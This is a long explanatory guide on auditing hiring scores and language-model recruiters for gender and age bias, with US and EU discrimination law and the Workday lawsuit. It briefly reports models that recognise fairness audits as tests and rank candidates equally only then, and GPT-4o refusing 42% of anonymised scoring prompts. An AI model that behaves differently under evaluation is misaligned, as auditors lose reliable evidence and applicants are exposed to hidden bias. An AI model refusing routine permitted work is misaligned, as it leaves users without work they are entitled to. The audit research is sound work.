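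An employer does not know how rejected applicants would have performed, so it can compare scores only on the people it hired. In the worked model with b = 0, suppose the company hired the top 10% of past candidates by Q + C. Among those hires, the full score still has an error of 1, and the letter-only score, refitted to the same people, has an error of 1.29. Deletion appears to add 0.29 to the error, but among all candidates it adds 1.00.

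The difference arises because everyone in the data was good enough to be hired. Anyone hired with a weak letter had high ability to make up for it, and vice versa. The hires therefore differ little in their total of Q + C, which leaves little for either feature to predict. The company will see the larger loss once it uses the letter-only score on real applicants.

Some vendors fill the gap in the data by labeling everyone without an interview as a failure, or by training a model to predict the recruiters' choices. Li and colleagues reject both methods because these methods treat a recruiter's decision as a measure of the applicant's quality. If the recruiters favored men, a score with gender's influence removed will look inaccurate because it disagrees with them.

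Li and colleagues instead estimated the missing outcomes by reweighting the applicants who were interviewed. If recruiters interviewed 1 in 20 applicants with a certain kind of résumé, and the model would have interviewed them all, each person interviewed stands for 20. The estimate is right if the interviewed applicants resemble the rest. Suppose the model would interview 50 theater majors, and recruiters interviewed only 5 of them. If those 5 were unusually good in ways their résumés didn't show, the model will overrate the other 45.

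The company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were much more lenient than others, so the researchers could test whether recruiters spotted hidden quality. If they did, the applicants chosen by strict recruiters should have been hired more often after the interview, and they were not. This makes the reweighted figures more believable for this company, where recruiters saw little beyond standardized résumé data. The same may not hold at a university whose professors read the letters and know the referees.

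Missing outcomes can also keep a mistaken score in use. In one simulation, Li and colleagues steadily raised the quality of Black applicants during 2018. The model with the bonus learned this quickly because it was already selecting some of them for interviews. The ordinary model took much longer because it rarely selected them.

An employer can reduce these problems as follows:

1. Choose a label that depends as little as possible on the people who made the earlier hiring decisions, such as a work sample graded without names.
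2. Train the unconstrained score and each fair score on the same applicants, and test them on applicants that none of the models has seen.
3. Compare the prediction errors, for men and women separately as well as together, and the average outcomes of the people each score would have chosen.
4. Interview a small random sample of the applicants that the current process would reject, and add their results to the data.
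5. Estimate how much of each difference could be chance. With only 50 outcomes to test on, the excess error of 0.25 in the worked model has a standard error of about 0.14.

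## Test the finished score for discrimination

Any of the earlier steps can fail without the employer noticing. The graph may be missing an arrow, or a grader may have recognized a woman's style in a redacted letter. The employer should therefore test the scores before using them to reject anyone. It can change only the gender on each application, change everything that gender influences, or compare the selection rates of men and women. These tests often give different results for the same score.

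### Change only the name or gender

A paired test runs the same application through the score once as a man's and once as a woman's. Researchers who test human employers this way call it a correspondence experiment. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) applies the method to language models and states its assumption that two people who differ only in their group should get similar decisions, so different treatment is evidence of discrimination.

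Suppose an employer tests 1,000 applications. In 30 cases only the man's version passes, and in 10 only the woman's, so the gap is 2 percentage points in favor of men. McNemar's test uses the 40 pairs with different outcomes and checks whether chance could split them so unevenly:

(|30 − 10| − 1)² / (30 + 10) = 9.0

Chance alone gives a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so the gap is probably real. If the split were 20 to 20, the gap would be zero, but 4% of the pairs would still have different outcomes, either because of gender or because the model answers inconsistently. The employer should report the share of pairs with different outcomes as well as the gap.

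Any score that uses neither gender nor names passes this test automatically, including Alice's original score. But Anna still scores 12 points lower than Adam because of features that the test doesn't change.

A paired test can also raise false alarms, because changing one feature may produce a record of an unlikely person. *FairLay-ML* (2024) describes a model that predicts whether people earn more than $50,000. The model predicts a high income for a Black male cleaner who works 80 hours a week, but a low one if only his sex is changed to female. The altered record still lists her as a husband, and when "husband" is changed to "wife", the model predicts a high income again. When judged against tests that also adjust such related features, tests that changed only the protected attribute flagged 20.4% of the harmless cases and missed 27.5% of the harmful ones.

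### Change everything that gender influences

The counterfactual test also changes the features that would have been different if the applicant had been of the other gender. The cut-off in the toy case is 95. Assuming that David, like Adam, would have studied information systems as a woman, the test gives the following scores.

| Candidate | Actual score | Only gender changed | Gender and its effects changed |
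|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 92 | 92 | 104 |
| Berta | 92 | 92 | 95 |
| Adam | 104 | 104 | 92 |
| Bruno | 95 | 95 | 92 |
| David | 117 | 117 | 105 |

Valério and colleagues summarize such results with two rates. The positive switch rate is the share of rejected applicants whom the score would accept if their gender were switched. The negative switch rate is the share of accepted applicants whom it would reject after the same switch. Alice's score rejects both women but would accept both as men, so the women's positive switch rate is 100%. It accepts all three men but would reject two of them as women, so the men's negative switch rate is 67%. The employer should calculate the rates for men and women separately, because a combined rate doesn't show which gender benefits.

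Switch rates count only changes that cross the cut-off. David would lose 12 points as a woman, but he would still pass, so the loss affects neither rate. If the university lowered the cut-off to 90, all five candidates would pass under either gender and both rates would be zero, although Anna would still be 12 points behind Adam.

The rates also depend on the graph. Under Bob's graph, gender changes only job experience, so each woman would gain 3 points as a man and each man would lose 3 as a woman. Both women would still switch to a pass, but only one man, Bruno, would switch to a fail, so the negative switch rate would drop to 33%.

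### Compare selection rates

The selection-rate ratio needs no graph. If a score selects 60 of 200 men and 40 of 200 women, the ratio is

(40 / 200) / (60 / 200) = 0.20 / 0.30 = 0.67.

This score falls short of the usual benchmark of 0.8, which comes from the four-fifths rule in American guidelines of 1978. This comparison doesn't address the benchmark's legal force.

With so few applicants, chance can move the ratio a long way. Statisticians usually calculate the margin on the logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error here is

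√(1/40 − 1/200 + 1/60 − 1/200) = 0.18.

Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives a 95% interval from 0.47 to 0.94. The interval excludes 1, so the score probably selects men more often. It includes the 0.8 benchmark, so the ratio might rise above that with more applicants. If the employer had selected 6 of 20 men and 4 of 20 women, the ratio would be the same, but the interval would run from 0.22 to 2.0.

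A fair score can also fail by chance. If a score gives 200 men and 200 women the same 25% chance of selection, the ratio of the lower selection rate to the higher still falls below 0.8 about one time in five. With 20,000 men and 20,000 women, the difference between selection rates of 30% and 29% is statistically significant, but the ratio is 0.97 and passes.

The ratio varies with the cut-off too. In the worked model of accuracy, the ratio under unawareness was about 0.32 when the employer took the top 10% and about 0.2 when it took the top 1%. At a lenient cut-off, a score that passes 99% of men and 90% of women has a ratio of 0.91, although it rejects women ten times as often. The employer should therefore calculate the ratio at the cut-off it will use and compare rejection rates too.

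You cannot tell from the ratio alone whether a score discriminates. The score that gave each man his letter rating and each woman 10 minus hers discriminated by gender, yet it had an acceptable ratio of 1. The letter-only score that took 50 of 100 men and 50 of 75 women had a low ratio of 0.75, even though gender changed nobody's letter.

Two influences can also cancel out. Suppose a model adds 3 points for a woman's name but takes an average of 3 points from women for missing work experience. Men and women then have the same average score, but Berta's name only makes up for her missing experience, while a woman with a full career gains 3 points. *PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026) separates such influences using 60,800 artificial résumés for five occupations, built from American population statistics so that gender, education and experience are related roughly as they are among real workers.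 It estimates how much of a gap in scores comes through qualifications and how much through proxies such as a name or home state.

They found patterns of discrimination that group comparisons alone had missed. Which differences count as job-related depends on their decision to treat years of experience as a qualification. Berta's missing year would count as job-related, even if she lacks it because an employer turned her down for being a woman.

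### Test rankings and unqualified applicants

Many hiring systems rank applicants instead of passing or failing them. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) adapt the tests to rankings in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*. They wrote 100 neutral résumés for each of five jobs and added nine combinations of personal details, such as gender, age and disability. They then checked who entered or left the top ten.

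At most 3.2% of applicants crossed that line after any change, which was within their 5% limit. But the top ten is only a tenth of the applicants. Among 500 applicants, 3.2% is 16 crossings, eight out and eight in, so the change in personal details replaced 8 of the 50 people on the shortlists. An employer should divide the number of people who lost a place by the number shortlisted, which here gives 16%.

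Yashwant and colleagues also include applicants who clearly do not fit the job. Otherwise, a system that raised the score of everyone with a certain identity could pass, since no qualified person would lose a place. They set their thresholds in advance, because someone who can adjust them after seeing the results can make almost any system pass.

A score that gives everyone the same number passes the tests for discrimination, with no switches and a ratio of 1, so a separate test is needed of whether the score reflects merit. Castleman and colleagues take a résumé that meets a job's requirements, add or remove qualifications, and check that the model ranks the stronger version higher. The best models they tested usually did so, but not always.

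### What audits of language models have found

Most recent audits give general-purpose language models a recruiter's role and run paired tests. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) wrote pairs of fictitious candidates for each of 6,007 real job postings. The candidates in a pair had the same education, employment and age, and differed only in name. The model decided whether each candidate should get a phone screen. They tested fourteen models for racial bias and thirteen of these for gender bias, with 48,048 gender pairs per model.

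The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, favored men by 1.92 percentage points. It accepted only the man in 1,750 pairs and only the woman in 827, so the two decisions differed in 5.4% of all pairs. Ten of the twelve later models favored women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points, and two showed no gap. The 0.18-point gap may be due to chance. Testing thirteen fair models at the usual 5% level gives about an even chance that at least one will look biased, and this gap is not statistically significant under a stricter threshold that allows for that. Only one of the models is from 2023, so we can't conclude from these results that other models of that time favored men.

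Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) offer an explanation for the newer pattern in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*. They tested 29 models on 177 occupations, stating each candidate's gender outright. Models that had gone through post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and human preferences, selected women 13% more often than identical men. Ten of these models also have a version without post-training, in which the advantage was about a fifth as large.

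Post-training helped some women, but it lowered women's relative chances by about 6% when a profile listed no work experience, which would matter for someone like Berta.

The preference for women also appears outside English-language hiring. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, put 60 résumés into the standard Japanese format and gave them twelve pairs of men's and women's names. Five models scored the women 0.162 points higher on average, on a scale from 1 to 10. In Alice's score, where a letter counts double, such a difference would add about 0.3 points, which would matter only to candidates very close to the cut-off.

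An instruction to ignore name and gender barely reduced the gap. Deleting the names removed nearly all of it, as expected, because the two versions of each résumé differed only in the name. As a side effect, GPT-4o refused to answer 42% of the prompts without names.

*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026), an Indian study, tested surnames instead of gender. It gave four models 210 résumés for 14 jobs, with surnames from either historically disadvantaged castes and tribes or other groups. It found no significant difference overall, but some individual scores differed sharply. One model scored the same résumé 55 for "Pooja Nadar" and 78 for "Pooja Duraisamy". Other gaps went the opposite way. Roy and colleagues picked out these cases after seeing the results, so the cases show that a different name can come with a large change in one person's score, but they don't establish a pattern.

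The direction can also depend on what the employer asks the model to produce. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, gave five models 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions for six ethnic groups, and asked for a salary estimate. Every model gave higher estimates for men, by 0.98% to 2.82%. Part of the gap came from the wording, because the male versions used words such as "decisive" and the female versions words such as "empathetic". On 300 résumés with the same wording in both versions, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in some models. This fits the earlier finding by Gerszberg and colleagues that models favored women for the job but recommended lower pay for them. An employer that uses a model for both shortlisting and salary offers needs to test each output.

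### Gaps that the test itself creates

Some audits make a model choose between two résumés, which can make it appear to discriminate severely when it would otherwise declare a tie. Chen and Xiao ran 41,717 such comparisons on nine models, using résumés with different ethnic cues. When the models had to choose, they selected minority candidates at 0.39 times the rate of Anglo candidates. When they could declare a tie, seven of the nine did so at least 94% of the time, and the apparent disadvantage disappeared.

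Forced choice exaggerates small preferences, because choosing one candidate always means rejecting the other. If a model picks the woman in 44 of 100 pairs and the man in 56, the ratio is 0.79 and fails the benchmark. A model that always picks whoever comes first will produce the same result if the man comes first in 56 pairs. Chen and Xiao's models overwhelmingly chose the first candidate. They also preferred résumés with an extra paragraph of neutral activities to those with ethnic cues in the same place, which Chen and Xiao attribute to a preference for complete documents.

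The order effect can favor either the first or the second résumé. Roy and colleagues found that all four of their models picked the stronger résumé more often when it came second, and two of them chose it less than half the time when it came first. An auditor should therefore show every pair in both orders and allow ties.

A yes-or-no shortlisting decision can hide a difference in scores. One of Roy and colleagues' models lowered a software engineer's average score from 72.0 to 59.5 after they deleted three required qualifications, but it still shortlisted every version. A paired test of that model's decisions would find no bias even if a woman's name lowered the score as much as the missing qualifications did.

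Models can also recognize a test. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent five recent models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage. The models always ranked candidates as equal when they differed only in name or only in a hobby. Asked openly what such a request was for, the models described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. An equal ranking on such requests is weak evidence of how a model would treat applicants who differ in other ways.

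Vohra and Ravikiran therefore also paired the names with files of varying quality, and the models rarely recognized this version as a test. None of their 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups showed a reliable gap. Their main question was about race, and they used only twelve files for each type of decision, so the result does not contradict the gender gaps above.

They also checked what their test could detect by planting biases of known size. The test measured a planted gap of 0.50 ranking positions as 0.48 but could not reliably distinguish gaps of 0.05 or 0.10 from zero. An employer can do the same by taking 2 points off every woman's mark in a copy of its data and seeing whether its test detects the change. One of their checks initially gave a wrong result, a gap of 0.32 points on a five-point scale, which shrank to 0.01 once they compared the groups on the same applications.

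Allowing ties does not stop a model from inferring ethnic background from an anonymized résumé. In the same experiments by Chen and Xiao, the models identified ethnic background whenever the text contained explicit cues. With faint cues, they did so 9% to 69% of the time, depending on the model. All the résumés listed the same language skills, so the cues came from the rest of the text. These models barely changed their scores in response, but an employer that switches models would have to repeat the test, because the new model may identify ethnic background more often and use it differently.

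### Age is harder to test

Audits of age bias are rarer, and most do not isolate age. Gao and colleagues kept age the same within each pair. Yashwant and colleagues always combined age with other traits in their altered résumés, and Yu and colleagues included only workers aged 18 to 44.

The existing evidence is mixed. *BiasLab* (2026) asked ten models whether organizations benefit more from hiring younger or older workers, and nine slightly favored older workers. One model disagreed with both positions, but more strongly with the one favoring younger workers. These questions asked for opinions, and a model's scoring of applicants may not match the opinions it gives.

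Blackham (2026), in *Over 45 and looking for a job?*, told ChatGPT that a technology employer wanted enthusiasm and new ideas, and asked which age group to hire. It suggested people aged 21 to 45, and some months later, people in their 30s to 50s. Two answers to a leading question are weak evidence of how the model would rank real applicants.

A larger study, covering nearly 40,000 résumés according to the trade site DIGIT, looked at age and gender together. According to Science News' *Biased online images train AI bots to see women as younger*, ChatGPT wrote résumés for people with men's and women's names and made the women 1.6 years younger on average. Stanford University (2025) reports that it also gave the women less experience and rated older men higher. The women's lower ratings may have resulted from the weaker résumés the model had written for them. An employer that lets a model summarize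 or rewrite applications before scoring them could get the same effect.

A paired test for age is hard to design because a realistic change of age requires changing other parts of the résumé. If the employer changes only Bruno's date of birth, making him 50 instead of 24, his résumé shows a recent degree and no work experience, and a low score might reflect the unexplained gap. If the employer also adds 26 years of work, the two résumés no longer show equal qualifications.

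One compromise is to give both versions the same ten years of relevant experience, but give the older one an earlier graduation date and an unrelated first career before those ten years. This isolates the effect of age fairly well for mid-career applicants. For someone like David, the employer can also run the counterfactual test on experience alone, since that is the only feature age influences in Alice's graph.

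### Test one decision at a time

The selection-rate ratio describes a whole group, but a rejected applicant wants to know about one decision. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, proposes the following test:

1. Divide the features into qualifications and proxies, where the proxies include the protected attributes themselves.
2. Score the applicant as usual.
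3. Set every proxy to the value of the favored group, leave the qualifications alone, and score the applicant again.
4. Subtract the second score from the first, and flag the decision if the two scores fall on different sides of the cut-off.

This requires scoring each applicant twice, and it works on a vendor's model whose internals the employer can't see. Barach tried it on American census records, treating an income above $50,000 as a successful application and using sex, race and being over 40 as the proxies. If a person reviewed the 5% of decisions with the largest change in score, they would find 55% of the applicants who failed because of the proxies. If the decisions were chosen by group membership instead, they would find 6%. Reviewers would need to look at 34% of the decisions to find 80% of these applicants.

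The test's success in finding applicants harmed by the proxies mostly shows that large changes in score tend to cross the cut-off, because the test itself defines who was harmed. Barach also trained the model on sex, race and age. A model trained without them would show no change in score unless the auditor listed other proxies.

One applicant in the example scored 28.1 and would have scored 66.3 with the proxies neutralized. The accompanying explanation attributes 9.8 points of the difference to sex, 7.2 to age and 4.5 to race, a total of 21.5 out of about 38 points. The explanation comes from a simpler model that only approximates the real score. An employer that gave this applicant these three figures would leave out almost half of the difference.

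Reversing every flagged decision raised the selection-rate ratio for sex from 0.08 to 0.45, still far below 0.8. Barach attributes the remaining gap to the link between sex and the features that count as qualifications, such as education and hours worked. Neutralizing proxies does not change those features, so Barach calls the method "model based, not causal".

In the toy case, the difference depends on the list of proxies. With only gender and name on the list, no score changes, as in the paired test. If the university adds department and sets it to computer science for everyone, Anna rises from 92 to 97 and the test flags her rejection. As a man she would have scored 104, because her mark and experience would have changed too. Berta stays at 92 and is not flagged, although she would have passed as a man. A man from information systems also gains 5 points, and the test may flag his rejection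 even though he would still have chosen information systems if he had been a woman.

To match the counterfactual test, the university would have to list every feature gender influences and set each one to the value this applicant would have had if their gender were different. That requires the graph and its equations, which the method was meant to avoid. Without them, a flag is a good reason for a person to reread the application, but the absence of a flag does not show that the decision was free of discrimination.

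## Check the method against discrimination law

Judges ask whether the employer treated applicants differently because of gender or age, or whether a neutral-looking rule disadvantaged one group without a good enough reason. They do not test the score against a causal graph. Counterfactual fairness is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a score to be lawful.

### Intent and effect in American law

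American employment law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment is when an employer treats someone worse because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact is when a rule that doesn't mention the attribute excludes one group more often and the employer cannot justify the rule. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits both. It covers sex and race but not age.

Disparate treatment requires intent, and knowing about a harmful effect is not the same as intending it. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) applies this rule to a lawsuit against the software company Workday. An employer whose tests show that its score disadvantages women does not commit disparate treatment just by keeping the score. But the test results would help a rejected woman prove disparate impact,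 which takes up to three steps:

1. The applicant identifies the practice, shows a significant disparity between groups, and shows that the practice caused it.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. The applicant can still win by naming an alternative that would serve the employer's needs with less disparity and that the employer refuses to adopt.

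In the worked model from the accuracy comparison, men and women perform equally well, but unawareness selected about three times as many men as women, which is enough for the first step. The employer would answer that marks predict performance. The applicant could then propose the letter-only score, which has no gap, but the employer would reply that it loses a quarter of the benefit of selecting by score. Descendant removal is a strong alternative only when the remaining features predict nearly as well as the deleted ones.

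The law has not settled how much accuracy an employer must give up. Fagan would require employers to drop a proxy whenever the model predicts equally well without it. In his bank example, once a statistician adds military service, which is unrelated to marital status, the model predicts just as well without the two signs of divorce. Where dropping proxies slightly reduces accuracy, he suggests that lawmakers cap how much proxy power a model may have. He would leave the search for better models to plaintiffs, provided they get data to test.

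### Direct and indirect discrimination in the EU

Two EU directives cover hiring, 2006/54 for sex and 2000/78 for age and several other attributes. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favorably than another person in a comparable situation because of one of these attributes. Indirect discrimination means using a neutral criterion that puts one group at a particular disadvantage, unless the employer has a legitimate aim and the criterion is appropriate and necessary for it. A criterion is not necessary if a less harmful one would work as well, so descendant removal can serve the same purpose here as in the third step of the American test.

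Under EU law, direct discrimination does not require intent. In *Dekker* (1990), the EU's Court of Justice held that refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant is direct sex discrimination, whatever the employer's motive. A model that lowers applicants' scores for taking maternity leave could therefore discriminate directly even if it never receives their gender. Employers can rarely justify direct sex discrimination.

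Even the outcome label can cause indirect discrimination. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, imagines a company that defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. If people with an immigrant background tend to live further from work and so arrive late more often, the label counts against them even when they do the job better. He also notes that a model can sort people into new categories unrelated to any protected attribute, and that most discrimination statutes do not cover this even if it is unfair.

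PhD selection does not always fall under employment law. Many European universities employ their doctoral candidates, so the directives apply. In the United States, admission to a doctoral program falls mainly under Title IX, which prohibits sex discrimination in education, and the Age Discrimination Act of 1975, which covers programs that receive federal money.

### Methods that use an applicant's gender

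Suppose a woman and a man both have a mark of 71, and the average mark is 68 for women and 72 for men. A score built on residuals puts her 3 points above her group's average and him 1 point below his, so he gets a lower score because he is a man.

Kusner and colleagues would call this equal treatment, because in their model the woman with a 71 would have had a 75 as a man. An American judge would probably call it disparate treatment. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court asked whether changing the employee's sex would have changed the employer's choice. Here a man with the same mark gets a lower score, which counts against the employer under that test.

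An older case resembles the use of residuals even more closely. The Los Angeles water department made women pay more into its pension fund because women live longer on average. The Supreme Court ruled against the department in *Manhart* (1978), although the average was correct, because the law protects individuals and many women do not live as long as the average man. Using residuals also applies a group average to individuals, because it treats every woman as having lost 4 points.

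A more specific rule, which Congress added in 1991, bars employers from adjusting the scores of employment-related tests, or using different cut-offs, on the basis of sex or race. Judges would have to decide whether a university mark or a résumé score counts as such a test. If it does, the methods that change a finished score carry the most legal risk.

| Method | What it does with a new applicant's gender | Main risk under Title VII |
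|---|---|---|
| Descendant removal | nothing | low, if the employer deletes features before it scores anyone |
| Residuals or hidden ability | compares the applicant with their own gender's average | disparate treatment |
| Averaged predictions | uses it to work out the counterfactual features | disparate treatment, and possibly the 1991 rule |
| Correction of an existing score | ranks the applicant within their gender | the 1991 rule |
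| Training with gender, then scoring everyone as the same gender | nothing | lower, but the weights still depend on gender |
| Permitted paths without correction | nothing | disparate impact, if the permitted feature is not job-related |

Legal scholars disagreed about such corrections before the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling on university admissions, and they were writing mostly about race. Among those Fagan cites, Pauline Kim argued that some ways of removing bias from a model are not discrimination and need no special justification. Jason Bent thought corrections that take race into account need the same justification as affirmative action. Sandra Mayson warned that putting race into a model may be intentional discrimination.

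In 2023, *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* strengthened the case against these corrections. The Court rejected admissions programs that used race as a negative for some applicants, and in a ranking, points added for one applicant push another down. The Court also wrote that universities cannot do indirectly what they cannot do directly. In 2025, it held in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* that members of a majority group need no extra proof in a Title VII case, so a man who lost his place to a correction could sue on the same terms as a woman. In 2026, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these laws, withdrew its guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans as inconsistent with Title VII, according to Law360's *EEOC Scraps Long-Standing Affirmative Action Guidance*.

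Defenders of corrections can still point out that the 2023 case concerned race in admissions, not sex in hiring, and was decided under the Constitution and a different title of the 1964 act. A correction for biased marking also differs from a preference because it aims to measure ability more accurately. In the worked model with b = 0, the residual score had the lowest possible error. The Court also let universities consider how race has affected a particular applicant's life. In Fagan's example, an applicant who has overcome discrimination can get credit for courage. Residuals don't fit that permission well because they give every woman the same adjustment, whatever happened to her. A university could instead credit a woman for writing about a teacher who steered her away from computing, but only if redaction has not deleted the passage.

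Descendant removal doesn't use anyone's gender, but an employer still chooses which features to delete with gender in mind. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because too few Black candidates had passed. The Supreme Court ruled that this was disparate treatment, because the city lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. The Court added that employers may consider how to make a test fair to all groups while they are designing it. The university should therefore finalize its list of features before it scores real applicants, and record that its aim is to keep gender out of the score, not to admit a particular number of women.

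EU law is at least as strict about methods that use gender. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the Court of Justice struck down the exemption that let insurers use accurate statistics to set different premiums for men and women. EU law does allow some positive action for an underrepresented sex, but in *Kalanke* (1995) the Court rejected a rule that automatically gave women priority over equally qualified men.

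### Work experience and age

Alice's graph has an arrow from age to job experience, so the causal rule deletes experience whenever age is protected. The American Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967 (ADEA) does not require that. In *Hazen Paper v. Biggins* (1993), a company had fired a 62-year-old man a few weeks before his years of service would have made his pension rights permanent. The Supreme Court held that firing someone to avoid paying a pension is not, by itself, age discrimination. Age and years of service usually rise together, but they are distinct because an employer can take account of one and ignore the other.

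The Court did not rule out age discrimination claims against an employer that uses years of service as a stand-in for age. A rejected applicant could make such a claim if a model learned to mark down anyone with more than twenty years of experience because past recruiters wanted young people.

The ADEA also protects only people aged 40 and over, and *General Dynamics v. Cline* (2004) allows employers to favor older workers over younger ones. David, who is 41, is the only one of the five candidates the ADEA protects. Descendant removal takes away the points for his experience, and he fails, although the ADEA would have let the university keep those points.

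Using residuals is worse for the 41-year-old. If, as before, each additional year of age comes with half a year more experience on average, he scores 16.5 points less than a 30-year-old when both have ten years of experience, solely because of his age. That is disparate treatment of a person the ADEA protects.

EU rules on age discrimination protect applicants aged 24 as well as those aged 41. Bruno could argue that points for experience put young applicants at a disadvantage. The university would have a good answer if experience helps with a PhD. Directive 2000/78 expressly allows minimum requirements for professional experience if they serve a legitimate aim by proportionate means. EU law also lets employers justify direct age discrimination more easily than direct sex discrimination. Some American states, including New York, protect younger adults too.

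### Can applicants sue over an age effect?

The Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under the ADEA in *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), but made them easier to defend against than claims under Title VII. The employer only has to show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, not that no less harmful method would have worked. A rejected applicant therefore cannot win a federal age case just by showing that the employer could have used descendant removal.

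*Smith* concerned people who already had jobs. The ADEA provision at issue forbids an employer to "limit, segregate, or classify his employees" in a way that deprives "any individual" of opportunities because of age. AARP (2026), the American advocacy group for older people, argues in a court brief that "any individual" must include applicants, because Congress would otherwise have written "employee" again. Opponents reply that the employer's act has to concern "his employees". They add that Congress inserted applicants into the matching provision of Title VII in 1972 but did not make the same change to the ADEA.

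Two federal appeals courts have sided with the opponents, both in cases about limits on experience. In *Villarreal v. R.J. Reynolds* (2016), the company's guidelines favored people two or three years out of college. In *Kleber v. CareFusion* (2019), the employer wanted a lawyer with no more than seven years of experience, and the applicant was 58. The first ruling binds federal judges in Florida, Georgia and Alabama, and the second binds those in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. Applicants in these states can still sue for intentional age discrimination. A federal district judge in California ruled the other way in 2017, and the question has come up again in the lawsuit against Workday.

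### *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's software, and that all of them rejected him. One rejection came at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. His lawsuit alleges that Workday's screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. No court has yet decided whether they do.

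In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let the disparate-impact claims go ahead. Workday had argued that a software vendor is not an employer, but she held that it can be liable as the employers' agent if they delegated the rejection of applicants to it. A spreadsheet maker would not be liable if an employer sorted applicants by date of birth, because the spreadsheet takes no part in the choice. She dismissed the intentional-discrimination claims but thought it plausible that the tools could infer Mobley's race and age from his résumé, which lists a degree from Morehouse, a historically Black men's college, and his graduation year, 1995. Leaving out race and age is therefore not enough to get such a case dismissed at the start.

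On May 16, 2025, the judge allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim as a group. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers those who applied through Workday's platform from September 24, 2020, and did not get its recommendation. She reasoned that whether the system disadvantages people over 40 is a question with the same answer for all of them. The decision was provisional and mainly let the plaintiffs notify others and invite them to join.

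The rulings of 2026 went mostly against Workday, with one important exception:

- On March 6, Lin held that applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the ADEA, HR Dive (2026) reports. Workday had pointed to Congress's failed attempts to add applicants to the law, and to a 2024 Supreme Court ruling that judges need not defer to agencies. Lin replied that the 2017 California decision had not depended on deference, and that she still found the EEOC's view persuasive.
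- On May 29, a magistrate judge let Workday keep its bias-testing data secret, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results for legal advice, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026), in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. The plaintiffs did not get the applicant data of Workday's customers from Workday either.
- On June 22, Lin allowed claims under California law by applicants from other states, since Workday allegedly ran the screening from its California headquarters. She also kept a claim that the software can screen people out through "proxy indicators" of illness, such as gaps in employment, as Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports. Workday calls the allegations false and says that its technology looks only at job qualifications.
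- In July, she refused to let Workday appeal the age question immediately, because an appeal would not bring the case closer to an end, according to Mealey's' *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026).

On November 10, Workday asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), which summarizes the filings, Workday argues that there is no evidence its features scored the overwhelming majority of these people. Workday also says applicants reported the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. It opposes broader classes for race, sex, age and disability as well. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

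Workday also points out that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age, because the data contain no ages. An employer that never records dates of birth makes it harder for a rejected applicant to prove discrimination, but it cannot show that its own score is fair. The May ruling also makes discrimination harder to prove, because plaintiffs who cannot see the tests or the applicant data will struggle to find the better models that Fagan expects from them.

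### Federal enforcement in the United States

Disparate impact is still part of Title VII, but the federal government has largely stopped enforcing it. An executive order of April 2025 told agencies to give such cases low priority, and in September the EEOC told staff to close all disparate-impact investigations, according to Maatman and colleagues. A former Amazon driver whose investigation ended this way sued the agency, but a judge dismissed her case in November 2025 and suggested she sue Amazon herself. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reports that the EEOC supported Mobley with a brief in 2024 but later deleted the AI guidance it had cited there.

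In December 2026 the EEOC approved a final rule rescinding its 1978 guidelines on employee selection, which contain the four-fifths rule, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026). Enforcement agencies used the four-fifths rule as a rough guide, and it was never a legal limit. A ratio above 0.8 never protected an employer, and one below 0.8 can still help an applicant in a private lawsuit. The guidelines never covered age. The EEOC also voted on December 8 to end the 60-year-old requirement that larger companies report the demographics of their workforce, according to the Associated Press' *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement* (2026). That removes a source of data that the plaintiffs against Workday had obtained in May.

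### State and city rules

States and cities have moved the other way. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) gives the dates for every place in the table except California.

| Place | Rule | Date | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | Local Law 144 | enforced since July 5, 2023 | a yearly independent bias audit, and notice to candidates |
| California | regulations on automated decision systems | in force since October 1, 2025 | state discrimination law applies to automated scores, and employers keep the records for four years |
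| Illinois | HB 3773 | in force since January 1, 2026 | no AI with a discriminatory effect on hiring, no zip codes as proxies, and notice that the employer uses AI |
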